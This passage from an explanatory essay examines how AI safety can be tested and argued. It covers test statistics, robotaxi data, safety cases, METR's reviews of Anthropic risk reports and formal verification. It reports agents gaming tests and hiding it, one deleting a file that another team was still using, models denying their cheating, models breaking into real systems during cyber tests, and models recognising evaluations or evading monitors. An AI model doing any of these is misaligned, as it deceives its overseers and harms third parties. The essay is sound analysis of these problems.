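By the time Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The main doubts were now whether the test setup was realistic and whether the automatic checker could recognize a failure. AI developers face much the same doubts. If a checker misses half of all failures at random, the limit on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If it misses every failure of one dangerous kind, running more trials will not reveal those failures.

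### The case of driverless cars

Driverless cars are a useful comparison because people have counted both the miles and the crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND research organization, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

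This was the most favorable case. If the cars were 20% safer than people, they would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving it, which would take the same fleet around 500 years. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until very many of them were on the road, which would make the public part of the test.

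The public has since done so. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is almost exactly RAND's figure, and some questions can be settled much better than others with that mileage.

The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. That is an 82% reduction, or roughly 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Kalra and Paddock had calculated that 161 million miles would be enough to detect even a 20% reduction in injuries, so chance cannot plausibly explain Waymo's result.

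The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently reached a similar figure. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. The researchers first had to remove duplicate reports and scrapes that a human driver would never report to the police. They warned that other driverless car companies do not publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

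Both results apply to the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five urban areas with little or no snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that the cars keep to roads mapped in advance. The comparison leaves out freeways and crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a freeway crash in which an SUV tried to get around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. A comparison of surface streets excludes such a crash, regardless of who was to blame.

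Waymo says that it has not driven enough miles to compare death rates, and it does not report deaths separately. At the human rate that RAND used, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles, so even a perfect record would mean only about three fewer deaths. A single death would raise the distance needed from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Even cars five times as safe as human drivers would have only a 55% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. The national death rate is also a poor comparison for Waymo, because it includes freeways and country roads.

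Waymo's cars had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. This indirect evidence suggests that the cars' death rate is probably lower too, assuming their serious crashes aren't much more likely to be fatal than those of human drivers.

Waymo's total also combines every version of its software. The company says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for firm conclusions about each one. A dangerous fault in a recent update would therefore hardly change the overall figure. To decide whether a new version is ready, Waymo relies on a safety case, a structured argument that draws on several kinds of evidence.

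### Why frontier models are harder to test

The rule of three assumes a fixed failure rate, independent trials and tests that resemble real use. A robotaxi company comes reasonably close to meeting these conditions because its cars do one job in a few cities and its test miles are real trips. A frontier model developer is much further from meeting them.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability always depends on where people use it. The same operating system can be dependable at one site and crash often at another, and the two knew of no way to predict its reliability at one site from its record at the other. People use a general-purpose model for legal advice, chemistry homework and running a company's servers, and they find new uses after its release. Three million answers to everyday questions without a failure would be almost no evidence of how the model behaves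 when it has a password and works unsupervised for a week.

Some users also look for failures on purpose. Random testing measures how often a failure comes up by chance, but an attacker who finds one prompt that works can keep using it. Gray Swan, a security startup, measures how well models resist jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of succeeding on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 tries on the first model and 12 on the second. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they might need fewer. But a company can block an account that keeps trying, and a successful jailbreak does not give anyone a working weapon.

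Frontier models also change quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its findings on GPT-6 Astra on September 28, 2026, and Gray Swan's report on the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed 50 days later. Strictly speaking, each new version sets the number of clean trials back to zero. AISI's results show why it is risky for developers to argue that a new model resembles the old one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did.

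An AI model may recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This problem has no real equivalent in steel or ordinary flight software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model can behave more carefully in tests without planning to deceive anyone, because training may have rewarded careful behavior in situations that look like tests.

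Suppose a model recognizes 99% of its tests and always behaves well in those, however it would behave in real use. Out of 3 million clean trials, only the 30,000 it did not recognize provide evidence about real use, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If the model recognizes every test, the trials set no limit. Testers do not know what percentage the model recognizes. They can search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

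Making tests more realistic and keeping them secret both make a model less likely to notice them. Gray Swan, for example, keeps its test items private so that developers do not end up training new models on them. But neither step can show that a model did not notice a test.

### How often current models fail

These statistical limits hardly matter yet for kinds of misbehavior that are common enough to show up in a modest test. One example is reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a loophole to get a good score instead of doing the task properly.

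Gray Swan published results for 20 models in December 2026. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent counts as cheating if, for example, it tampers with the scoring program or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report this.

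GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports cheating rates of 4.1% for each of Anthropic's leading models (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5), 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The gap between the best and worst models suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating. But 0.8% is 8,000 times one in a million, and an agent that cheated at this rate would have a 55% chance of doing so at least once in 100 tasks. The comparison with real work is rough, since Gray Swan chose the scenarios, and most cheating is far from catastrophic. Cheating may still be a warning sign, because InternetUA also reports Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training later showed more serious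 misalignment.

About 370 runs give a 95% chance of catching a model that cheats 0.8% of the time. If Gray Swan's next model never cheated in 370 runs, this would only show that it cheats less than about 0.8% of the time. Tests of this size can therefore show that an agent fails a strict standard, but not that it meets one.

Cheating also makes other test results less reliable. A model that finds a loophole may appear to have completed a difficult task that it could not do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that testers found cheating in all of their capability evaluations. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that all five models in one set of AISI's cybersecurity tests cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. Testers therefore have to check what a model did rather than rely on its account.

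### When the test itself causes harm

A failure during testing can cause harm, though the discussion so far has assumed that it doesn't. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. A safety check at release would have come too late to prevent the break-in, and the unreleased research prototype involved would never have had one.

AISI says that in several recent incidents, AI systems attacked real targets outside the limits of their tests, although they were told only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. For its work on GPT-6 Astra, AISI therefore used language models to simulate the entire setting, including the targets, so nothing the model did could affect a real system. The simulation also let AISI turn off the filters that normally block such attacks and see what the model would attempt.

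Simulation makes testing much safer, but a simulated company may differ from a real one in ways that matter, and a model may detect the difference. Tests on real systems are more informative, but failures during them are more dangerous. Before testing a powerful agent on real systems, a developer needs good reason to think that the test will not cause serious harm. That evidence must come from other sources, such as simulated trials, experience with earlier models and inspection of the barriers around the test.

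## Safety cases and the doubts they leave

Testing alone cannot show that a frontier model meets a strict risk limit, so a developer must add other evidence and explain why the combined evidence is enough. Engineers do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Britain's Ministry of Defence asks for "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case", a definition that Feakins, Habli and Morgan quote in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

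A safety case has four parts. The claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this bridge can carry 40-ton trucks". The evidence is the facts engineers have collected, such as the result of a load test. The argument explains why those facts support the claim, perhaps because the test load was heavier than any truck that will cross. The operating conditions define where the claim applies, so nobody can use the case to justify sending a 60-ton truck across.

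A safety case can easily go from evidence to claim without an argument linking them. Feakins and colleagues found this gap in a published framework for AI. Its designers gave evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but did not explain how the evidence supported it. A model's failure on 50 hacking tests supports that claim only if someone can explain why a model able to invent an attack would have passed them.

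### From reactors to language models

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. It extended them to offshore oil after explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and engineers now also write them for cars, hospital systems and high-rise buildings. In a safety case, the operator explains how the plant meets a goal set by the regulator. Regulators could instead write a detailed rulebook, but they would need to know the technology well enough to specify details such as which valve to fit. Nobody can yet write such a rulebook for frontier models, which explains much of the appeal of safety cases for AI.

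The idea of safety cases spread quickly among AI developers in 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute made them a research topic that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies.

However, the method doesn't fit AI well. As Lee, Zhu and colleagues explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), the designers of an aircraft or a reactor start from a precise specification, list the ways each part could fail, and update the case when the design changes. But AI developers discover what a model can do after training it, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model may not control when that model changes.

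Lee and colleagues also point out that developers often have no agreed right answer to check a model against, so they argue that a system is no worse than whatever it replaces. Such comparisons can hide a growing risk. If each of ten successive models is 10% riskier than the one before, a difference few tests could detect, the last is about 2.6 times as risky as the original.

### Four kinds of argument

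Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments a developer might make about an advanced AI system into four types.

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model is too weak to cause the harm in any realistic setting. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might be capable of causing the harm and relies on external measures, such as monitoring and restricted access, to prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model would not cause the harm even if it had the ability and the opportunity, because it behaves as intended. A deference argument relies on the judgment of an AI adviser that people have reason to trust, which examines the model and concludes that it is safe.

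Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on inability at first and to need the other types of argument, which are harder to make, as models improved. A chemist can check whether a model gives correct instructions, but good behavior in tests is much weaker evidence of trustworthiness, since the model may have recognized the tests. A deference argument also needs an earlier safety case for the AI adviser it relies on.

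### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to show that its chatbot cannot seriously help people without laboratory training make a certain toxin. It defines serious help as more than doubling their chance of success compared with using a search engine. This inability argument might have five steps.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people mostly fail at one stage, working out why a laboratory procedure went wrong | Interviews with specialists and records of past attempts | A simpler method avoids that stage |
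| The company's tests measure help with that stage | Specialists compare the test problems with real ones | The tests use written questions, but users can send photographs of their work |
| The testers got the best performance the model can give | They tried extra training, better prompts and software tools | The model deliberately underperformed, or outsiders find a better way to use it |
| Volunteers with the model did hardly better than volunteers with a search engine | A trial with a harmless substitute for the toxin | The trial was too small to detect a doubling |
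| People will use the model only under the conditions of the tests | Security measures and limits on accounts | Someone steals the model and retrains it, or the company gives it new tools |

The fourth step could easily miss a real effect, although it looks the most scientific. If 5% of volunteers succeed with a search engine, the company would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10% with the model. A trial with 20 people in each group would probably find no clear difference, whether or not the model helped.

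The last step depends on the operating conditions, which can change even if the model does not. A company that connects its chatbot to a system for ordering chemicals has to reconsider the whole case, including the first step, because the stage an untrained person finds hardest may have changed.

### How doubt accumulates

The example needs all five steps to be right. If each has a 95% chance of being right, and the chances are independent, the chance that all five are right is

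0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77.

If a safety case depends on five independent claims all being true, and the company has 95% confidence in each, its confidence in the conclusion should be only 77%. To reach 95% for the whole argument, it would need about 99% confidence in every claim. Longer arguments lower the total further, since 100 independent claims at 99% each give only 37%.

The 77% is the probability that the argument holds, which can differ from the probability that the model is safe. If a step is wrong, the model may still be too weak to help anyone, but the argument no longer gives a reason to think so.

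The steps of a real safety case are rarely independent. If one mistake would undermine all five, the chance that the argument holds could be as high as 95%. If at most one step could be wrong at a time, the chance would be 75%. Assuming independence is therefore fairly cautious for a single chain of claims.

It is dangerous to assume that separate arguments for the same conclusion are independent. Suppose the company adds a second argument, also with a 77% chance of holding, that its filters would block the toxin instructions even if the model knew them. If the two arguments are independent, the chance that both fail is only about 5%. If they share one of their five steps, such as the assumption that the model did not deliberately hide its abilities, that chance rises to about 8%. Adding more arguments that rely on the same assumption cannot bring it below 5%.

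### Looking for defeaters

The last column of the table lists defeaters, which are specific reasons why a step might be wrong. The computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby made the search for defeaters central to their method in *Assurance 2.0: A Manifesto* (2020). People who write safety cases usually want the system approved, and they can easily collect supporting evidence and stop. Under Assurance 2.0 they must also write down each defeater they can think of, then refute it with evidence, narrow the claim so that the defeater no longer applies, or record it as a remaining doubt for the decision-maker to accept or reject.

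Bloomfield and Rushby borrowed their standard, indefeasibility, from philosophy. A justification is indefeasible if no new information would overturn it. Someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock has a true belief and a normal reason for it, but is right by luck. Learning that the clock had stopped would overturn their justification. In practice, assessors have to judge whether they have searched thoroughly enough to think that no such information remains.

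Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to check that the reasoning is sound before they attach probabilities to it. This is sensible, because a high probability attached to a bad inference is worse than none. But the method can deal only with doubts that somebody has thought of. Reactor engineers can draw on decades of accidents when they list possible doubts, while AI developers have only a few years of incidents involving much weaker models.

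Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried the method on an argument that a model was too weak to help with cyberattacks. They found it hard to put numbers on their confidence, but trying to do so improved the case. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they had language models play a panel of experts who give estimates, read one another's reasons and revise. They also proposed a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first. The panel is transparent and cheap to run, but similar models may agree because they make the same mistake.

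### When the argument itself is wrong

A very low risk figure comes from an argument, and the argument may be flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) put this into a formula in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper prompted partly by fears that a new particle collider could destroy the Earth. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

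Suppose an argument puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. The second half of the formula, the risk from a flawed argument, is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which is a thousand times the argument's estimate.

The argument can support its own figure only if, in this case, the risk would be below about one in a million even without the argument. The collider came close to meeting this condition because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. Physicists therefore had fairly little reason to worry about mistakes in their other calculations. Frontier AI has no comparable record because advanced AI systems do not occur in nature.

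The chance that an expert argument is flawed may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues give the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Their arithmetic was correct, but they had left out a reaction because they wrongly treated one form of lithium in the bomb as inert. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

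The formula is a good reason to distrust any AI safety case that concludes the risk is very small, unless separate arguments with different assumptions support that conclusion.

### A safety case that failed

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably escaped and touched a very hot air duct. The danger came from design choices made decades earlier, and the Nimrod's safety case should have caught it. The defence ministry and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the safety case between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

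The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He found that BAE Systems had left around 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and had not made this clear to the ministry. The assessors had rated a fuel leak in the relevant part of the aircraft as improbable, although leaks were common in the fleet. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which led people to treat the safety case as paperwork.

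Defenders of safety cases reply that this was bad practice and does not show that the method is flawed. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep the method, but with shorter, clearer documents called "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues say that "paper safety", a box-ticking exercise that only confirms what its authors believe, results from doing safety cases incorrectly.

The reply is partly fair, because one bad safety case doesn't discredit the method, just as one botched operation doesn't discredit surgery. But surgery has a measured record of success, and the engineer Nancy Leveson (2011) complained that people promoted safety cases with very little evidence that they reduced accidents. AI companies should also find the Nimrod failure familiar, because the people who wrote that safety case had a commercial interest in finishing, a long record without disaster, and an outside adviser who didn't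 stop them.

Feakins and colleagues think AI developers risk producing paper safety because they start too late. In aviation, engineers begin the safety case with the design and maintain it until the aircraft retires. They test whether a propeller survives a bird strike, but that test is only one step in showing that they designed the aircraft carefully. Much of the work on AI starts with a finished model and asks whether it is safe to release. The developer then calls it safe because nobody has found a problem. Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards before training and reduce them, for example by changing the training process so that a model learns less about weapons.

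This is good advice where developers understand how a decision changes the risk. A model that never saw a set of weapons instructions is less likely to repeat them. The advice is harder to follow for misalignment, because nobody knows which training choices reliably produce a trustworthy model. An aircraft engineer can explain why a thicker wing spar is stronger, but AI developers usually have to train the model and test it to find out whether a change helped, so they face the problems of testing again.

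### How far current arguments reach

Anthropic's risk reports are among the most detailed public attempts to argue that frontier models are safe enough, and METR's reviews of them show where the arguments are weak.

In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Their three main claims were that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

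METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepts the first claim and mostly accepts the other two. METR's main doubt was that Opus 4 might act on misaligned aims "instinctually", without writing down any reasoning that a monitor could catch. METR thought this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. It also wanted Anthropic to say which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong, which is close to asking for a list of defeaters. The review process also improved the report, with METR listing six significant issues in an earlier version and three in the published one.

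The next reviews were more critical. In March 2026, METR (2026) warned that Claude Opus 4.6 might have recognized some of the tests in its alignment assessment, which would weaken the results. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a small internal survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably disagree with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

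#### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had by July 15. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The section on misalignment considers the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organization uses it to tamper with the organization's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in its February report to "low".

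Anthropic separates misalignment it has already seen from misalignment it may have missed, which could affect a model's behavior everywhere or only in certain situations. For each of these three kinds, the risk is roughly the chance that the problem exists, times the harm it would cause, times the chance that safeguards fail. Anthropic combines several of the types of argument that Clymer and colleagues described. It claims that its models probably cannot act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that monitoring would probably catch harmful behavior. It also had Claude review the assessment, which is a small step towards deference.

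Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model is severely misaligned everywhere without anyone knowing, but only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would then prevent a catastrophe. If, for illustration, the first phrase meant a 2% chance, safeguards failed in 30% of such cases, and every failure led to a catastrophe, the risk would be 0.6%. This is low in everyday speech, but more than twice the 0.25% limit that one researcher proposed for a company's whole lifetime.

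Even that multiplication assumes that the safeguards would work as well against a hidden problem as against any other. Several parts of the case rely on the same assumption, because Anthropic treats the lack of observed misalignment as evidence that there is little of it, which works only if its models cannot hide misalignment well. A model that could fool the alignment tests would also be better at avoiding the monitors, so both defenses might fail together. In the illustration, the risk would then be close to the full 2%. Anthropic's own list of limitations begins with the possibility that its models are better at covert action than it believes, and also includes evaluation awareness and sudden changes as models grow.

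#### What METR concluded

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

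Jurkovic and colleagues at METR accepted only what Clymer and colleagues call the inability argument, and had serious doubts about the arguments from control and trustworthiness. The inability argument is enough for a low rating today, but it will not last, because each gain in ability weakens it. In October 2025, Anthropic could point out that Opus 4 was unreliable on tasks longer than tens of minutes. By May 2026, Claude was writing most of the company's code.

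METR had much greater access to Anthropic's evidence and reached a similar conclusion about a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk. But it considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is meant to alert the company before the risk becomes high.

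#### Evidence from real incidents

Incidents that came to light in 2026 bear on the claim that Anthropic would notice misalignment. During a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 acted outside the scope of its task in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic had not yet reviewed the records of those runs when it published its August risk report.

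Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during tests. The company first searched about 141,000 records and found three of the cases. It missed the fourth, from January, because it had overlooked a set of records in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found that case in August while preparing records for METR.

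Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is evidence that such break-ins were rare, but it is weaker evidence about subtle misbehavior, partly because Claude was checking the work of other Claude models and may share their blind spots. Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide their actions in these four incidents, yet one incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Monitoring that can miss open misbehavior for that long gives limited assurance that it would catch a model trying to evade it.

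### A forecast from January 2025

The AI safety researcher who proposed the 0.25% limit thought that companies would have less than a 20% chance of making a safety case that met it if they built AI better than top human experts within about four years. The case would have to cover theft of the model by the most capable governments, which the researcher doubted any company could prevent in time. It would also have to rule out scheming, in which a model hides its real aims and behaves well until it has a chance to act on them.

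Even if all the evidence about scheming turned out favorable, the researcher expected to be left with about a 3% chance of it, and thought things had only about a 15% chance of going that well. The company would then have to get from 3% to 0.25%. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how strong the further evidence would need to be. Odds of 0.03 to 0.97 are about 0.0309, and odds of 0.0025 to 0.9975 are about 0.0025. Dividing the first by the second gives 12.3, so the company needs evidence about 12 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. (The researcher's figure was 13, a difference that hardly matters.)

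The number of tests the company needs depends on how often a scheming model would fail them. If it would fail half the time and a safe model would always pass, four independent tests would be enough. But if the scheming model recognized 99% of the tests and misbehaved only in the rest, the company would need about 250.

A company might instead rely on safeguards that keep even a scheming model from causing a catastrophe. The researcher thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a company couldn't cut risk tenfold with such safeguards and remain competitive. Multiplying the 15% by the remaining 60% gives about 9% for this route, if the two are independent, and a tenfold reduction would still fall slightly short. Theft would remain a separate problem. The estimate of under 20% is therefore consistent with the researcher's other numbers, though all of them are personal judgments.

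Another hope was that earlier AI systems would speed up safety research. On optimistic assumptions, the researcher thought they might add the equivalent of six years of work. But about five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need their own safety cases, at least to show that they would not sabotage the research.

The four-year forecast runs until January 2029, so its main prediction is still open. Events so far mostly support the reasoning behind it. METR could not confidently rule out misalignment from Anthropic's report, even for models whose limited abilities made ruling it out easier. The researcher also predicted that no company would hold back on its own merely because it could not make a strong safety case. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic has since revised its safety policy and dropped its commitments to slow or stop unilaterally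 when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

Companies have changed their public position more than their behavior. In early 2025, the researcher noted that few had officially said slowing down for safety might ever be good, but said this could change as AI became more capable. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by September 2026, several of their leaders were calling for a slowdown, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Neither company had promised to wait for a safety case that met a strict limit. The researcher had expected companies to accept only short delays.

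### Whether to gather evidence first

Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks it is too early to concentrate on checking safety cases. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would rather see outside investigators produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge it. METR's October review gives her point some support, because someone who read only Anthropic's public report would have thought better of the company's monitoring than METR did.

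The researcher who made the 2025 forecast also worried that a company may build tests that would help its case if they came out well but would change nothing if they came out badly. The researcher preferred work that could produce clear evidence of danger or show which safety techniques work best.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already requires developers to collect evidence about risk throughout development. This leaves little disagreement in principle, because a safety case that lists its defeaters also provides a list of experiments to run. In the toxin example, the company could start by testing whether photographs make the model more helpful. The result would be useful even if the company never finished the safety case, provided that the company would change its plans after a bad result.

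## Mathematical guarantees of safety

Tests and safety cases always leave some doubt, so a group of researchers wants developers to prove mathematically that their AI systems are safe. A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. For example, the equation (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1) proves that any two odd numbers add up to an even one, which nobody could establish by testing every pair. Engineers apply the same idea to some computer chips and critical software through formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that a system meets a written specification.

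*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general framework for giving mathematical guarantees of AI safety. The 17 co-authors include Bengio and Russell, who advised on the 2023 open letter, and Tegmark. The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check the AI against the specification, and produces either a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

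The AI itself can remain a black box. It proposes an action, and the action goes ahead only if the verifier approves it.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | A low grade | A middle grade | The top grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can interpret | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
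| Safety specification (0–7) | 1: a panel of people judging by intuition | 3: handwritten formal rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: ad hoc tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They think strong guarantees need a verifier of grade 8 or higher. At grade 8, the verifier can stop after a finite search and calculate how much it has left unchecked. Most of today's tests of frontier models would fall between grades 1 and 4.

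### Programs that carry their own proofs

A year earlier, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) had proposed building such checks into the machines that run AI. The proposal started from proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula described in 1998. A program comes with a proof that it will obey certain rules, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Finding a proof can take enormous effort, but checking one takes little computation, and a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. An untrusted AI could therefore write both the program and the proof.

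Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware to enforce this, arguing that however intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what's provably impossible". An AI chip would run only programs that came with a valid proof, and a DNA synthesizer would fill only orders that came with one. These checks would block terrorists at every stage of using AI to design and spread a virus.

This is certainly true in mathematics. With a physical machine, the impossibility holds only as far as the machine matches its mathematical description.

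### A tank that must not overheat

Suppose an AI controls the temperature of a chemical tank whose contents become dangerous above 50°C. Each minute, the AI chooses a temperature change u, anywhere from 3 degrees of cooling to 3 degrees of heating. The weather and the chemistry add a change d, which the engineers cannot predict but have never seen exceed 1 degree in either direction.

The world model is that a tank at temperature T will be at T + u + d a minute later, with d between −1 and 1. The specification is that T never exceeds 50. Between the AI and the tank sits a gatekeeper, a small program that allows the AI's choice only if

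u ≤ 49 − T,

and otherwise orders full cooling.

The theorem is that if the tank starts at or below 50°C and behaves as the world model describes, it will stay at or below 50°C forever. The proof takes one line. If the gatekeeper allows the AI's choice, the next temperature is

T + u + d ≤ T + (49 − T) + 1 = 50.

If it orders full cooling instead, the next temperature is at most 50 − 3 + 1 = 48. Either way, a tank that is within the limit now will be within it a minute later, and the same reasoning applies to every minute after that.

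The proof assumes nothing about the AI. It holds even if the controller is an enormous neural network that nobody understands, or a misaligned one that is trying to burst the tank. Evaluation awareness, which undermines many tests, does not affect the proof.

### What the theorem leaves open

The world model could be wrong, in which case the theorem would still be true but might not apply to the real tank. For example, full cooling removes only 3 degrees a minute, so if an impurity sets off a reaction that adds 4, the tank heats up by a degree a minute whatever the gatekeeper does.

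The specification could be incomplete. It sets no lower temperature limit, so the AI could chill the tank until the contents freeze and crack a pipe. It also doesn't cover pressure or anything else the AI might do with a network connection.

The hardware could be faulty. If the thermometer reads 2 degrees low, a tank at 50°C appears to be at 48°C. The gatekeeper then allows more heating, and the tank can reach 52°C. Engineers can add a margin for sensor errors, but only for those they think of. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

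They also give a simple formula for the first of these problems. If the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system with a proof will meet its specification for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

A year has 525,600 minutes, so if ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 59% chance of a safe year. To guarantee an annual risk below one in a million, ε would have to be below about two in a trillion. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 3 million years of observations to establish that from experience alone.

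So the proof moves the problem of rare failures from the AI to the world model. This still helps, because the physics of a tank stays the same when a company releases a new AI model. Evidence about the tank still applies, while test results for the old model may not.

### Writing down what counts as harm

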